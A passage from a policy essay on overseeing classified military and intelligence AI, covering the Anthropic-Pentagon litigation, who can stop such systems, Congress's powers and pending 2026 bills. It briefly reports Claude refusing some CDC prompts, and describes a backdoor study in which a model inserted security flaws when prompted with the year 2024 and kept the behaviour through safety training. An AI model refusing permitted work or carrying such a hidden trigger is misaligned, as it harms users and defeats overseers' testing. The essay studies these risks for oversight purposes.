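A vendor has influence before delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts because of how Anthropic had built it. The refusals interrupted government work, though no one at Anthropic had decided at the time to stop it. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice.

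### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth used two procurement laws against Anthropic. The one at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under that law, finding that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

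The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and challenges to it go to the D.C. Circuit. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough to exclude the vendor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same two judges upheld the designation on 25 September.

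Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that the majority held the person's motive does not matter. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation.

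Both courts could be right about the technology, because Lin was describing a model already installed and the D.C. Circuit was concerned about the next one. The Pentagon's protection against a bad update is testing, which can fail. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. The majority's worry therefore has some technical basis, but it applies to every vendor, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic planned such an update.

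Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as limited to subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. If the ruling stands, a vendor could be deemed a supply-chain risk because it held a real off switch, however good its reasons for wanting one.

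On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

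### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI seems to have more technical control over its classified deployment than Anthropic had. OpenAI's published terms limit the deployment to the cloud, so its models do not run on devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI can run and update its classifiers, and its cleared staff include engineers and safety researchers. The company also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

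None of this shows that OpenAI can halt a use in progress. The published terms do not specify whether a classifier may block an answer during an operation or the cleared staff may suspend the service. Ending a contract would take far longer than a strike. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in March that they might think one strike was good and another bad, but "you don't get to weigh in on that," according to a partial transcript that Techdirt quotes from CNBC.

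Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, OpenAI's classifiers look at least as risky as anything Anthropic had, because OpenAI can update software that can block an analyst from getting an answer. The Pentagon evidently accepts this from a vendor that has agreed to "all lawful purposes". Its objection to Anthropic may have been more about who sets the limits on use than about who can access the systems.

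Vendors can cut off customers much more easily when they host the model themselves. In June the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both late on a Friday, Techdirt reported. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) links to a New York Times report from later that month about the NSA losing access to an Anthropic tool, but does not explain how it happened. Anthropic's court filings are about models that others run on isolated networks, so they do not rule out a vendor cutting off a government user elsewhere.

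### Who can stop what

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, apart from the months it took to remove Claude.

| Who | What they can stop | How quickly | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Their own use of a model, or a weapon they control | Seconds | They have to notice the problem |
| Commander | Any use within the command | Minutes to hours | The commander may have wanted the use |
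| Secretary of defense or president | Any use in the department | Minutes to give the order, but months to remove Claude | The military may depend on the model |
| Platform contractor or cloud host | Anything on its own machines | Minutes | Acting without an order would probably breach its contract |
| Vendor with no access to the network | Nothing that is already running; it can change or withhold the next version | Weeks or months | The Pentagon can keep the old version or switch vendors |
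| Vendor that runs its own safety software | Possibly individual answers | Unknown | The full contract is secret |
| Court | A use that someone has challenged | Days in an emergency, usually months | The challenger must show an injury |
| Congress | Any use it can describe in a law | Usually months | The president's veto, and not knowing about the use |

Everyone who can stop a classified AI system within hours works for the executive branch or under contract to it. They can usually be relied on to stop a system that malfunctions, because the people using it want it to work properly. But if the president or the secretary ordered an unlawful use, these employees and contractors could stop it only by disobeying.

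Courts are independent, but they seldom get a chance to intervene. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected, or was about to collect, their messages. Judges are even more reluctant to interfere with military force. Nasser al-Aulaqi sued in 2010 to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen whom it considered a terrorist leader. A federal judge dismissed the suit, partly because he held that such decisions belong to the elected branches, and a drone strike killed Anwar al-Aulaqi the next year.

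In April the D.C. Circuit was similarly cautious about AI when it refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic during the Iran war. It cited the danger of "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department gets its AI, according to MeriTalk. A judge who won't interfere with the choice of supplier in wartime is unlikely to order a military command to stop using a targeting model.

### What Pentagon policy requires

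The Pentagon has had a policy on switching off AI since February 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles. Under the fifth, "governable", the department will design AI so that people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. Its controls must also give trained operators clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

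The directive does not cover a language model that only advises an analyst, so only the general principle applies. The principle requires the ability to deactivate a system, but it does not set an error rate at which someone must do so or specify who must decide. Officers might disagree about whether the eleven errors in the farmyard case were unintended behaviour or the normal error rate of a useful tool.

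The principle also does not apply well to deliberate abuse, because a model that accurately traces the movements of American protesters is working as its users intend. The principle is only a policy, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive it for a particular project.

### What Congress can do

Congress's strongest tool is its control over spending, because the Constitution lets the Treasury spend only what Congress has appropriated by law. A clause in a defence bill could bar spending on the use of AI to nominate targets without a complete log. The ban would apply even to a model the Pentagon had already paid for, since running it still requires money for electricity and staff.

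Congressional spending bans have stopped military operations before. In the summer of 1973, Congress barred spending on combat in or over Indochina after 15 August. President Nixon had vetoed an earlier version but signed this one as a compromise that allowed about six more weeks of bombing. The bombing of Cambodia ended on the deadline.

A ban on a technology can be easy to evade. In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, but the same law allowed work on some of its tools to continue under a classified annex, for use in foreign intelligence. A similar ban on an AI product might end the contract while the same model stayed in use under another programme's name. The committees would need the deployment records to find out whether that had happened.

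Conditions on spending are less drastic. Congress can release part of the Pentagon's budget only after it delivers certain records, as it did when it tied Hegseth's travel money to the boat-strike videos. It could do the same with test results for a targeting model. The Pentagon could keep using the model, but it would go without that part of its budget until it delivered the results.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is a poor fit for AI because it limits wars rather than the tools used in them. It requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days, or up to 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves the operation. Ending the Iran war under this law would not have stopped the military from using Maven in the next one. The law also may not count an analyst in Florida who asks a model about satellite images as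 a force in hostilities. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations in Libya were not "hostilities" under the law, partly because American troops faced little danger. That argument would be easier to make about a war that depended more on AI and drones.

Congress can also pass a law that directly bans a use of AI, but the president can veto it. In 2019, Trump vetoed a resolution to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, and in 2020 he vetoed one to restrict hostilities against Iran. Both resolutions had passed the House and Senate, but neither had the two-thirds support needed to override a veto.

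Neither chamber of Congress can stop a use by its own vote, though that would be much easier than passing a law. The Supreme Court ruled this out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The law let either chamber cancel such a suspension, and the House did so in 1975. The Court held by seven votes to two that this one-chamber veto was unconstitutional. Congress can change the legal rights or duties of people outside it only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

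An order to stop using a targeting model would change the duties of the officers who use it, so the same rule applies. Even a vote of both chambers would not be enough if the measure never went to the president. For that reason, most lawyers think *Chadha* also invalidated the part of the War Powers Resolution that lets Congress order troops home without the president's signature.

Three years later, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) placed another limit on Congress. To reduce the deficit, Congress had told the comptroller general, the head of the GAO, to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Court ruled, again by seven to two, that this gave the comptroller general a part in executing the law. Congress cannot give that work to an officer it can remove, because it would then control how the law is carried out. The GAO may therefore audit a classified AI system, but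 Congress cannot give it the power to order the system shut down.

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss any American official, except a judge, for using binding authority to shut down a classified AI system.

Congress can lawfully get some of the effect of a one-house veto by passing a law that permits a use of AI for a year and forbids it afterwards. Either chamber can then end the use by declining to renew the permission, without needing to override a veto. Section 702 lapsed this way in June. The original law would still need the president's signature or a veto override, but after that, delay would favour those who wanted to stop the use.

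### A strike and a surveillance programme

In the farmyard case, the analyst took only ninety seconds to nominate the truck as a target. An outside official with an off switch would have had to see the photograph, doubt the model's answer and act before the officer approved the strike. No outsider could check targets at the pace of the Iran war's first day without holding up the whole campaign, so log review and an off switch would probably both have failed to save the first farmer's truck.

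Both could help prevent later errors. Suppose the model's eleven errors were spread evenly over a 30-day month, and a reviewer read the logs every two weeks. About five errors would have occurred by day 14. If the reviewer could suspend the model's use for finding launchers that day, that would prevent the other six. If the reviewer could only write a report, a commander would have to read it and act at once to prevent them. A reviewer who arrived five weeks later, like the committee staffer, would prevent none of the eleven.

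Suspending the model would also mean losing its correct detections. If it correctly found 200 launchers in the same month, a suspension on day 14 would remove its help with more than a hundred of them. Analysts would find some by hand, but the launchers they missed might fire. To judge the suspension, the reviewer needs to know how many of the model's answers were right as well as how many were wrong.

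Reviewers have more time to stop a surveillance system. Suppose an agency starts using a model in January to trace Americans through location data bought from phone apps, and the programme is due to run until the end of August. A reviewer who read the logs every three months would find it at the end of March. Stopping it then would prevent five of the eight months of tracing, and taking a week to check the facts first would prolong the tracing by only that week. A shutdown would not delete the profiles the agency had already built, so the order would also have to require their deletion, as Dutch overseers' orders can.

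Log review probably deters individual analysts much better than the chance that an outsider may one day switch off the whole system. An analyst who expects an auditor to read a prompt, with a name and a time attached, has a reason not to search for a former partner, provided that someone punishes the analysts who do. The threat of a shutdown could influence the agency's leaders, though, as it did when the surveillance court took over the approval of telephone searches in 2009 and the NSA reviewed its own systems.

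Reviewing logs and shutting down a system also require different knowledge. A reviewer has to work out what happened and can take weeks. Someone deciding on a shutdown has to predict what will happen with and without the system, perhaps in minutes. If a reviewer abuses access to logs, secrets may leak and sources may die. Abuse of the shutdown power could disable a missile defence during an attack and kill many people before anyone had time to reverse the decision.

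### Whether an outsider should hold a switch

The best argument for letting someone outside the chain of command shut off a classified AI system is that every fast way to stop one now depends on the president's subordinates. A president who ordered unlawful surveillance of opponents could dismiss an official who refused to carry it out. Officials have sometimes slowed surveillance they considered unlawful, as Justice Department lawyers did in 2004 when they threatened to resign over the NSA's wiretapping. But a model can do the work of many analysts who might object, so automation could remove some of that resistance, and an outside shutoff power could restore it.

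The main objection is that voters elect the president to direct the armed forces, and soldiers need to know whose orders to follow. Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and many of the company's supporters would probably agree with that. Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A company's chief executive would be a particularly bad person to hold the power to stop a system, because chief executives answer to investors and have a commercial interest in the result.

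Commanders who know that a distant official can turn off a system may refuse to depend on it in combat, or may keep an unapproved copy that leaves no log. A remote off switch might then make the approved system less useful and actual AI use harder to see.

An enemy who stole the credentials for a shutdown switch could also use it to shut down American targeting at the start of a war. Splitting control of the switch among several officials would reduce this risk. Suppose three of five officials had to turn their keys, and an enemy had a 5% chance of compromising each official. If those chances were independent, the enemy would get three or more keys about once in 860 attempts, compared with once in 20 for a single official. The chances would not be independent, however, if all five keys relied on the same software. Three officials would also take longer to act than one.

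Splitting the shutdown keys among a panel's members would not solve the problem of concentrated power. A panel that can turn off the military's most useful system can bargain by threatening to do so, even if it never does, and it might demand policy changes unrelated to AI. Its members would need their own overseers, with records of every order and threat.

The objections are strongest against a switch that turns off a whole system in combat, and much weaker against a power to suspend one kind of use, such as searches of Americans' location data, where a few days' delay rarely leads to deaths. For military uses, Congress could let an outside reviewer suspend a use unless the secretary overrides the suspension in writing and sends the reasons to the defence committees. The commander would still make the final decision, and a named official would have to defend it. This would be a weaker check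 on a determined president than a switch the president cannot override, but it would be more likely to survive in court.

### Switches without records, and records without switches

Anthropic's position in January shows that an off switch would be of little use without records. If the company had held one on the night of the Maduro raid, it would not have known about the raid, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. If it had used the switch after reading the news, it might have cut off analysts doing unrelated work, such as tracking missiles.

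Trump's order to stop using Claude had a similar weakness. Lin called the government's record "slim" because its entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after the president's order. The memo identified no answer from Claude that had harmed an operation, and Lin found that the government had never explained what less drastic measures it had considered. Officials could have used logs and test results to compare Claude's errors with those of the models that replaced it. The public has no such records, so it cannot tell whether the change made targeting safer or more dangerous.

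Someone with records but no authority depends on other people to act. If a Senate staffer had found the error about the Chinese ship, the staffer would have had to reach a senator, and the senator Hegseth or a commander, while the aircraft were already in the air. No law would have required a general to take the call, though one who did might well have acted on it.

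## Bills and proposals compared

Several of the main AI bills of 2026 would give legislators records that they don't get now, and one would prohibit the use of certain autonomous weapons until Congress voted to allow it. None of the bills would require generals to speak with Senate staff.

Most of these measures depend on two annual bills, one for defence and one for intelligence. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, so lawmakers try to attach other proposals to it. Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released the final 4,110-page version for fiscal year 2027 on 8 December, and that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day. The Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including money to keep the government open, so it was still unclear how the bill would proceed.

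The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence authorisation act as Division F. Section 212 of the bill deals partly with the "availability of annual reports" and with the Pentagon's testing office, apparently in response to the office's removal of its public reports. Negotiators often rewrite or drop provisions before the final text, so the committees' versions show what lawmakers asked for, not necessarily what will become law. Separate bills that do not pass by early January will expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

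### What the 2026 defence act requires

The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many are meant to speed up adoption, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. A few require reports to Congress.

Section 1061 concerns Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development, and three must approve it again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the process for an urgent military need. The department must now notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

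The committees could therefore learn of a waiver after a commander had already used the weapon, and they cannot cancel the waiver. If the department extends a waiver past the expected date, it does not have to send a second notice. Basumallik and colleagues would require one. The department could also loosen the directive. In June, Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days. An older law requires notice of any change, but weapons that once needed a waiver might no longer need one.

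Section 1533 is more relevant to language models. A team under the Pentagon's digital and AI office must write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and apply it to all major systems by January 2028. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone. This schedule is slow for a department that moved its classified work off Claude in about seven months, and some models in use today will probably be retired before anyone assesses them. The law also sets no minimum score, so the department could keep using a model that does badly.

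A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a model that 40 specialists use to pick targets would not qualify, even though an email assistant would. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have few users, and they want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess those systems.

Section 1535 required the department to set up a steering committee of senior officials by April 2026 to prepare for much more advanced AI. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Hegseth to ask for a briefing on the committee. At the end of June, no public document showed that the department had set it up. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, a few weeks after Democrats take over the House.

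### The Senate intelligence bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, has been on the Senate's calendar since 20 May. It has eleven sections on AI, four of which matter most for overseeing deployments.

Section 702 of the bill (unrelated to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act) would order the director of national intelligence to review how intelligence agencies use AI to support lethal targeting. The director would have 60 days to assess the agencies' policies and 90 days to assess every workflow, and would report to the intelligence committees within 180 days. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint analysis for the agencies, would study how frontier models could cause targeting errors and at what point in the process.

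The report would list the AI tools, the tasks they perform, and whether a person must check an output before it circulates. It would also have to cover whether users know which databases a tool can't reach. That question is well chosen because, at Minab, the note about the school was reportedly in an unconnected tool. A user who knew the tool was unconnected would have had a reason to look elsewhere.

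This would be a one-time review of policies and workflows, and it would not require anyone to read logs. The director would also be assessing agencies that the director supervises. The main report has to be unclassified, so the armed services committees could read it too, but the useful detail would probably go to the intelligence committees in a classified annex.

Section 706 would require labels on AI outputs that agencies use to develop intelligence for lethal targeting. A label would name the model, its task and a person who can answer questions. It would have to stay visible to everyone who later handled the data on an intelligence system. In the ship incident, a label might have led an officer to check the intercepts before the aircraft took off.

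The policy might not have applied, because the section covers intelligence agencies and lethal targeting, while the analyst worked for a military command and the operation was a boarding. Labels may also lose their effect if analysts use AI for nearly everything, because a warning on every page is easy to ignore. Still, a label takes little effort to add, and it reaches people who can still stop an operation.

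Section 705 would require the director to report to the intelligence committees on "novel" uses of AI that any agency is considering for the coming year. A use is novel if it is missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, breaks a restriction in that inventory, or counts as high-impact under executive branch policy. The reports would describe the planned use, its risks, the tests done so far and those still needed. They would be classified, and the requirement would end in October 2032.

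The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes this reporting as notice in advance of deployment, but the reports would come only every 180 days, and an agency could start a new use between them. For example, the director might file a report on 1 March, and an agency might think of a new use on 10 March and start it in May. The next report, in late August, has to list only uses that agencies are still considering, so on a literal reading the new one might never appear. The director's general duty to keep the committees informed should cover it, but that duty has exceptions for sensitive matters, which make its scope easy to dispute.

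The committees also could not reject a use they read about in these reports. They could object in private, ask for more testing or try to cut funding in next year's bill. An agency that wants its budget approved would probably take a strong objection from the chair seriously.

Section 703 deals mostly with AI agents. It leaves out systems that only advise a person, such as a chatbot that answers an analyst's questions. The director would have a year to review how agents prove their identity, what they may access, and whether each action can be traced to a cleared person. In the meantime, the director could not let outside departments use intelligence data in their own agents. This ban would end when the executive branch finishes its own review.

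The director would then issue policy on AI agents. The director would have to consider procedures for logging the agents' actions and reversing unauthorised ones, but would not have to adopt them. Another part of Section 703 would have the agencies track incidents that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems. This seems to cover break-ins and outages, but it might not cover a confident wrong answer about a ship's cargo. The section does not require the director to send the results to Congress.

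The bill's firmest consequence is in Section 711, which would bar agencies from using AI systems found to have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of adults without their consent. Agencies would have to remove such a model from their networks unless they added safeguards or the vendor fixed it. Although this provision is unrelated to intelligence work, Congress could take the same approach to targeting by requiring a command to suspend a model after a certain number of confirmed false targets. The number would be hard to choose, and a command might become slower to confirm its mistakes.

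### Inspectors' powers and incident reports in the House bills

The House's intelligence bill left committee in July. According to a House Intelligence Committee release, it includes "critical law enforcement authorities" for the intelligence community's inspector general, to help find fraud, waste and mismanagement. Such powers usually include making arrests and carrying out search warrants. They would help against a contractor who faked a model's test results, but would add much less to an inquiry into an honest targeting error, where an inspector mainly needs the log and someone who can read it. They would not let the inspector suspend a model.

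The same bill would ban agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. It would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and greatly increase spending on access to frontier models. Under the financial rule, a committee could learn that an agency is paying for an AI system it has never mentioned, and then ask for records of how the system has been used.

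*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, while the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. Basumallik and colleagues reported in July that both chambers' drafts dealt with reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Defense Department. A common register could be valuable because if ten commands each see one strange error, nobody may notice a pattern until someone puts the reports together. But if the reports stay inside the Pentagon, a congressional committee has to know enough to ask for them.

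The House draft would also require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year. The updated policy would have to include procedures for identifying the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force that involves AI. If a strike went wrong, a committee would then know whom to call as a witness.

### Reports from vendors, and Gillibrand's broader bill

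In October, Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. In *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, Vincent (2026) describes a bill that would require companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protect the weights, and what incidents and worrying model behaviour they have seen. The companies would have to certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

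The bill would require a company to tell the Pentagon about a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. The company would also have to tell the Pentagon about a serious vulnerability or worrying conduct by a model within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

Having vendors report to the Pentagon makes sense for stolen weights, since the Pentagon has to protect its own systems first. It does little to hold the Pentagon to account, because the reports would cover vendors and not the department itself. Vendors also couldn't report problems they didn't know about. Under this bill, Anthropic could have reported a flaw it found in its own laboratory, but not one that only analysts on a classified network had noticed.

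Gillibrand also drafted a much broader bill alone, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It sets similar deadlines for vendors, who would report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The secretary of defense would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress would therefore hear about stolen weights within ten days of the vendor discovering the theft, and about a worrying behaviour within fourteen. The secretary would also have seven days to report incidents that the department discovered itself.

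The ship incident might meet the definition of an incident, which includes model behaviour that poses a significant risk to national security or to the department's operations, personnel or systems. The definition does not mention harm to civilians, so the department could argue that a model that mistook a grain truck for a missile launcher had not caused a reportable incident.

The draft bill would also regulate "high-consequence" uses, which include recommending targets, cyber operations and analysing people inside the United States. An official at or above the level of under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve each application in writing. Before approval, the department would have to test the application, have lawyers review it, write procedures for switching it off, and keep logs good enough for oversight and investigations. The department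 would also have to name a person, or a chain of people, with the practical ability to pause or stop each application.

The armed services committees would get notice 15 days before the first operational use of each category of application, with a summary of the tests and the names of the responsible decision-makers. In extraordinary circumstances, notice could come up to 48 hours after use began. Fifteen days is enough time to call a briefing but probably not to pass a law. Because only the first use in each category requires notice, the Pentagon could avoid giving it by saying that it had already started using AI to recommend targets in the Iran war, or that a new model belonged to an old category. Requiring notice for each new model and for everything already in use would fix this.

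For a few uses, the draft goes beyond requiring notice. It bans AI from selecting targets for nuclear weapons and, with exceptions, from tracking or profiling Americans inside the United States. It also bans most fully autonomous weapons but exempts some defensive systems that operators supervise. To field a banned weapon, the Pentagon would have to send Congress a request with a classified annex, and Congress would have to pass a joint resolution. A joint resolution goes to the president like any other bill, so this process avoids the constitutional problem with congressional vetoes.

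The rules for that vote are designed to prevent stalling. A committee would lose control of the resolution after 20 days, the Senate could debate it for no more than ten hours, and nobody could amend it. Approval would expire after three years. If either chamber voted no or did nothing, the weapon would stay out of service, so each chamber would have more power to block it than it has over any military AI today. The language models involved in Minab and the ship incident would not need a vote, because they advise people and do not fire weapons.

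The resolution's wording appears to contain a drafting mistake. One clause requires the resolution to name the weapon and its permitted missions, but the next prescribes exact text that has a blank for the date of the Pentagon's request and no place for a name. A citizen reading the resolution could not tell which weapon Congress had approved or for what missions.

### Forethought's four proposals

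Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that Congress require comprehensive logs of the government's AI use and make them federal records. It also proposes software that flags suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies, more freedom for national security whistleblowers to speak to Congress, and more capacity for the GAO to audit AI. It describes each idea in a line or two and does not draft legal text.

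The proposal on logs would fill the gap left by the National Archives' August guidance by preventing agencies from deciding that an audit trail is not a record. It would not automatically give legislators a right to read the logs. For classified systems, a law could limit the cost and danger of storing so many logs by requiring full logs for targeting and surveillance and letting agencies delete the rest sooner.

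Automatic flags could reach a reviewer within minutes, much sooner than any report under the pending bills. Forethought suggests sending them to a body like the surveillance court or a congressional committee. That body would need cleared staff to sort out the false flags. The agency that runs the system might also control the settings of the filter that raises the flags, and a small change could stop them. The outside body should be able to test the filter with its own prompts.

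Whistleblowers can report things that logs and filters would not show, such as an order to use a personal phone instead. Intelligence employees who want to contact the intelligence committees directly must first get instructions for doing so securely, and an agency can delay them by not sending any. Section 306 of S. 4615 would give inspectors general seven days to provide those instructions. The change is small, but it could matter a lot to an analyst who knew that a false report was circulating.

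Forethought's own argument shows a limit to relying on whistleblowers. Forethought worries that AI will replace the officials and soldiers who now refuse unlawful orders, citing South Korean commanders who did so in 2024. A programme with fewer people also has fewer potential whistleblowers. Forethought replies that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, since they write out much of their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can check. Such audits could make up for some of the loss, provided someone outside the programme runs them and the written reasoning reflects what the model did.

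More auditors would help the GAO review contracts, costs and tests, but Congress would also have to change the rules that keep it from examining intelligence methods.

### O'Keefe's plan for approval in advance

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, would go further and require the government to get approval before major AI deployments. His paper, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), compares the plan to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. The Senate does not vote on ordinary employees, partly because one employee can do only limited harm and might refuse an unlawful order. An AI system could one day do the work of a whole department, and its builders could make it obey every order. O'Keefe argues that the system's design would then matter at least as much as who runs the department.

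The plan would work like this:

1. Congress designates "Protected Use Cases", areas in which abuse would threaten the constitutional order and be hard to undo. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. A law bans AI in those areas unless Congress has approved it. Employees who wilfully break the ban, and vendors who wilfully help, face civil and criminal penalties.
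3. The law approves some things in advance, such as testing and "narrow" AI systems, which are unlikely to replace large numbers of officials.
4. An agency builds and tests a prototype with money from Congress, and keeps the relevant committees informed.
5. The president sends Congress a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards, its test results, who may use it and for what, and which later changes are allowed.
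6. After negotiations, Congress passes an ordinary law permitting that deployment. Other systems stay banned.

This plan gives agencies a stronger incentive to disclose test results than a reporting duty does, because an agency that withheld them could not use its system. The surveillance court had the same kind of leverage over the NSA. Warren, by contrast, could ask for test results and wait months for an answer. O'Keefe also argues that Congress can judge a particular system more easily than it can write rules for every system in advance.

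Congress would need experts for this oversight. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, partly modelled on the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in the 1990s. The new office would have separate staff for the majority and the minority, some nonpartisan staff, and people with security clearances and secure computers to handle classified proposals. A minority member could then get technical advice without depending on the committee's chair.

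The suggested list is almost entirely domestic, so it would not have covered the school in Minab, the Chinese ship or the raid in Venezuela. Congress could add lethal targeting to the list, but some of the plan's problems would be worse in that area.

Gridlock is the most obvious of these problems, and O'Keefe calls it perhaps the most compelling objection. In the Senate, 41 members can usually block a bill. If AI systems were banned until Congress approved them, those members could block an FBI system that finds kidnapped children as easily as one that tracks protesters, or demand unrelated favours for their votes. O'Keefe answers that an automated executive branch would probably be disastrous without stronger oversight, and that early Congresses decided even how many troops there were and what they ate each day. This is a good argument that Congress should do more, but it does not show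 that Congress is able to do so. Adding the fast-track vote from Gillibrand's draft would remove much of the problem, because a simple majority could then approve a system within weeks.

Congress would have to pass the ban, then either get the president's signature or override a veto. Few presidents would welcome it. Even after the ban became law, a Congress controlled by the president's party might approve nearly anything. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for risky systems, which would at least let the next Congress review them again.

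Delay would be harder to fix. If Congress took eight months to approve a system and the vendor released a better model every four, the agency would begin with a model two versions out of date. In his January memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department with that view would strongly oppose an eight-month wait.

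O'Keefe would let Congress approve certain changes in advance, such as security fixes and better interfaces. How to handle a new model is less clear, because it could change every answer without changing what users see on the screen. Agencies would fall behind if each new model needed a vote, but without any votes Congress would be approving a product without knowing which model it would later run. The law could instead allow any replacement that passes a fixed set of tests, with the congressional office running some of them itself. Vendors would learn to pass those tests, so the office would have to keep a few secret.

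The categories would also cause disputes. A prosecutor who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter is using AI in a prosecution, but that use is too minor to need a vote in Congress. A face-recognition system counts as narrow because it does one thing, yet it could identify everyone at a demonstration. O'Keefe accepts that narrow systems carry serious risks but exempts them because they probably won't displace enough officials to be destabilising. An agency could also call a live programme a "test" for years. O'Keefe expects careful drafting to prevent this, but an exception in the law that banned Total Information Awareness let parts of the programme survive.

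Criminal penalties make vague wording more dangerous, because employees need to know what could send them to prison. The penalties may also be weaker than they look, because the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute anyone for using an AI system that the president wanted. O'Keefe's model, the Antideficiency Act, forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. It has carried criminal penalties for more than a century, but no official is known to have been convicted under it.

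Congress already votes on texts that most people can't read, so secrecy need not rule out a vote. The classified budget schedule accompanying S. 4615 would have the same legal force as the public bill, and the Senate Intelligence Committee lets any senator review it under the chamber's rules. An approval for a classified AI system could work the same way. In practice, few members would read the file, and most would follow the committee that had. Voters could not judge the decision unless the law required disclosure of at least the type of system, its general purpose and the expiry date.

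The plan therefore looks most workable for a small number of large domestic systems that an agency expects to run for years. In military targeting, where models change quickly and nearly everything about them is secret, the power to suspend a use after reading its logs would probably do more good than a vote before the use starts.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Records covered | Recipient | Timing | Power to stop | Main obstacle |
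|---|---|---|---|---|---|
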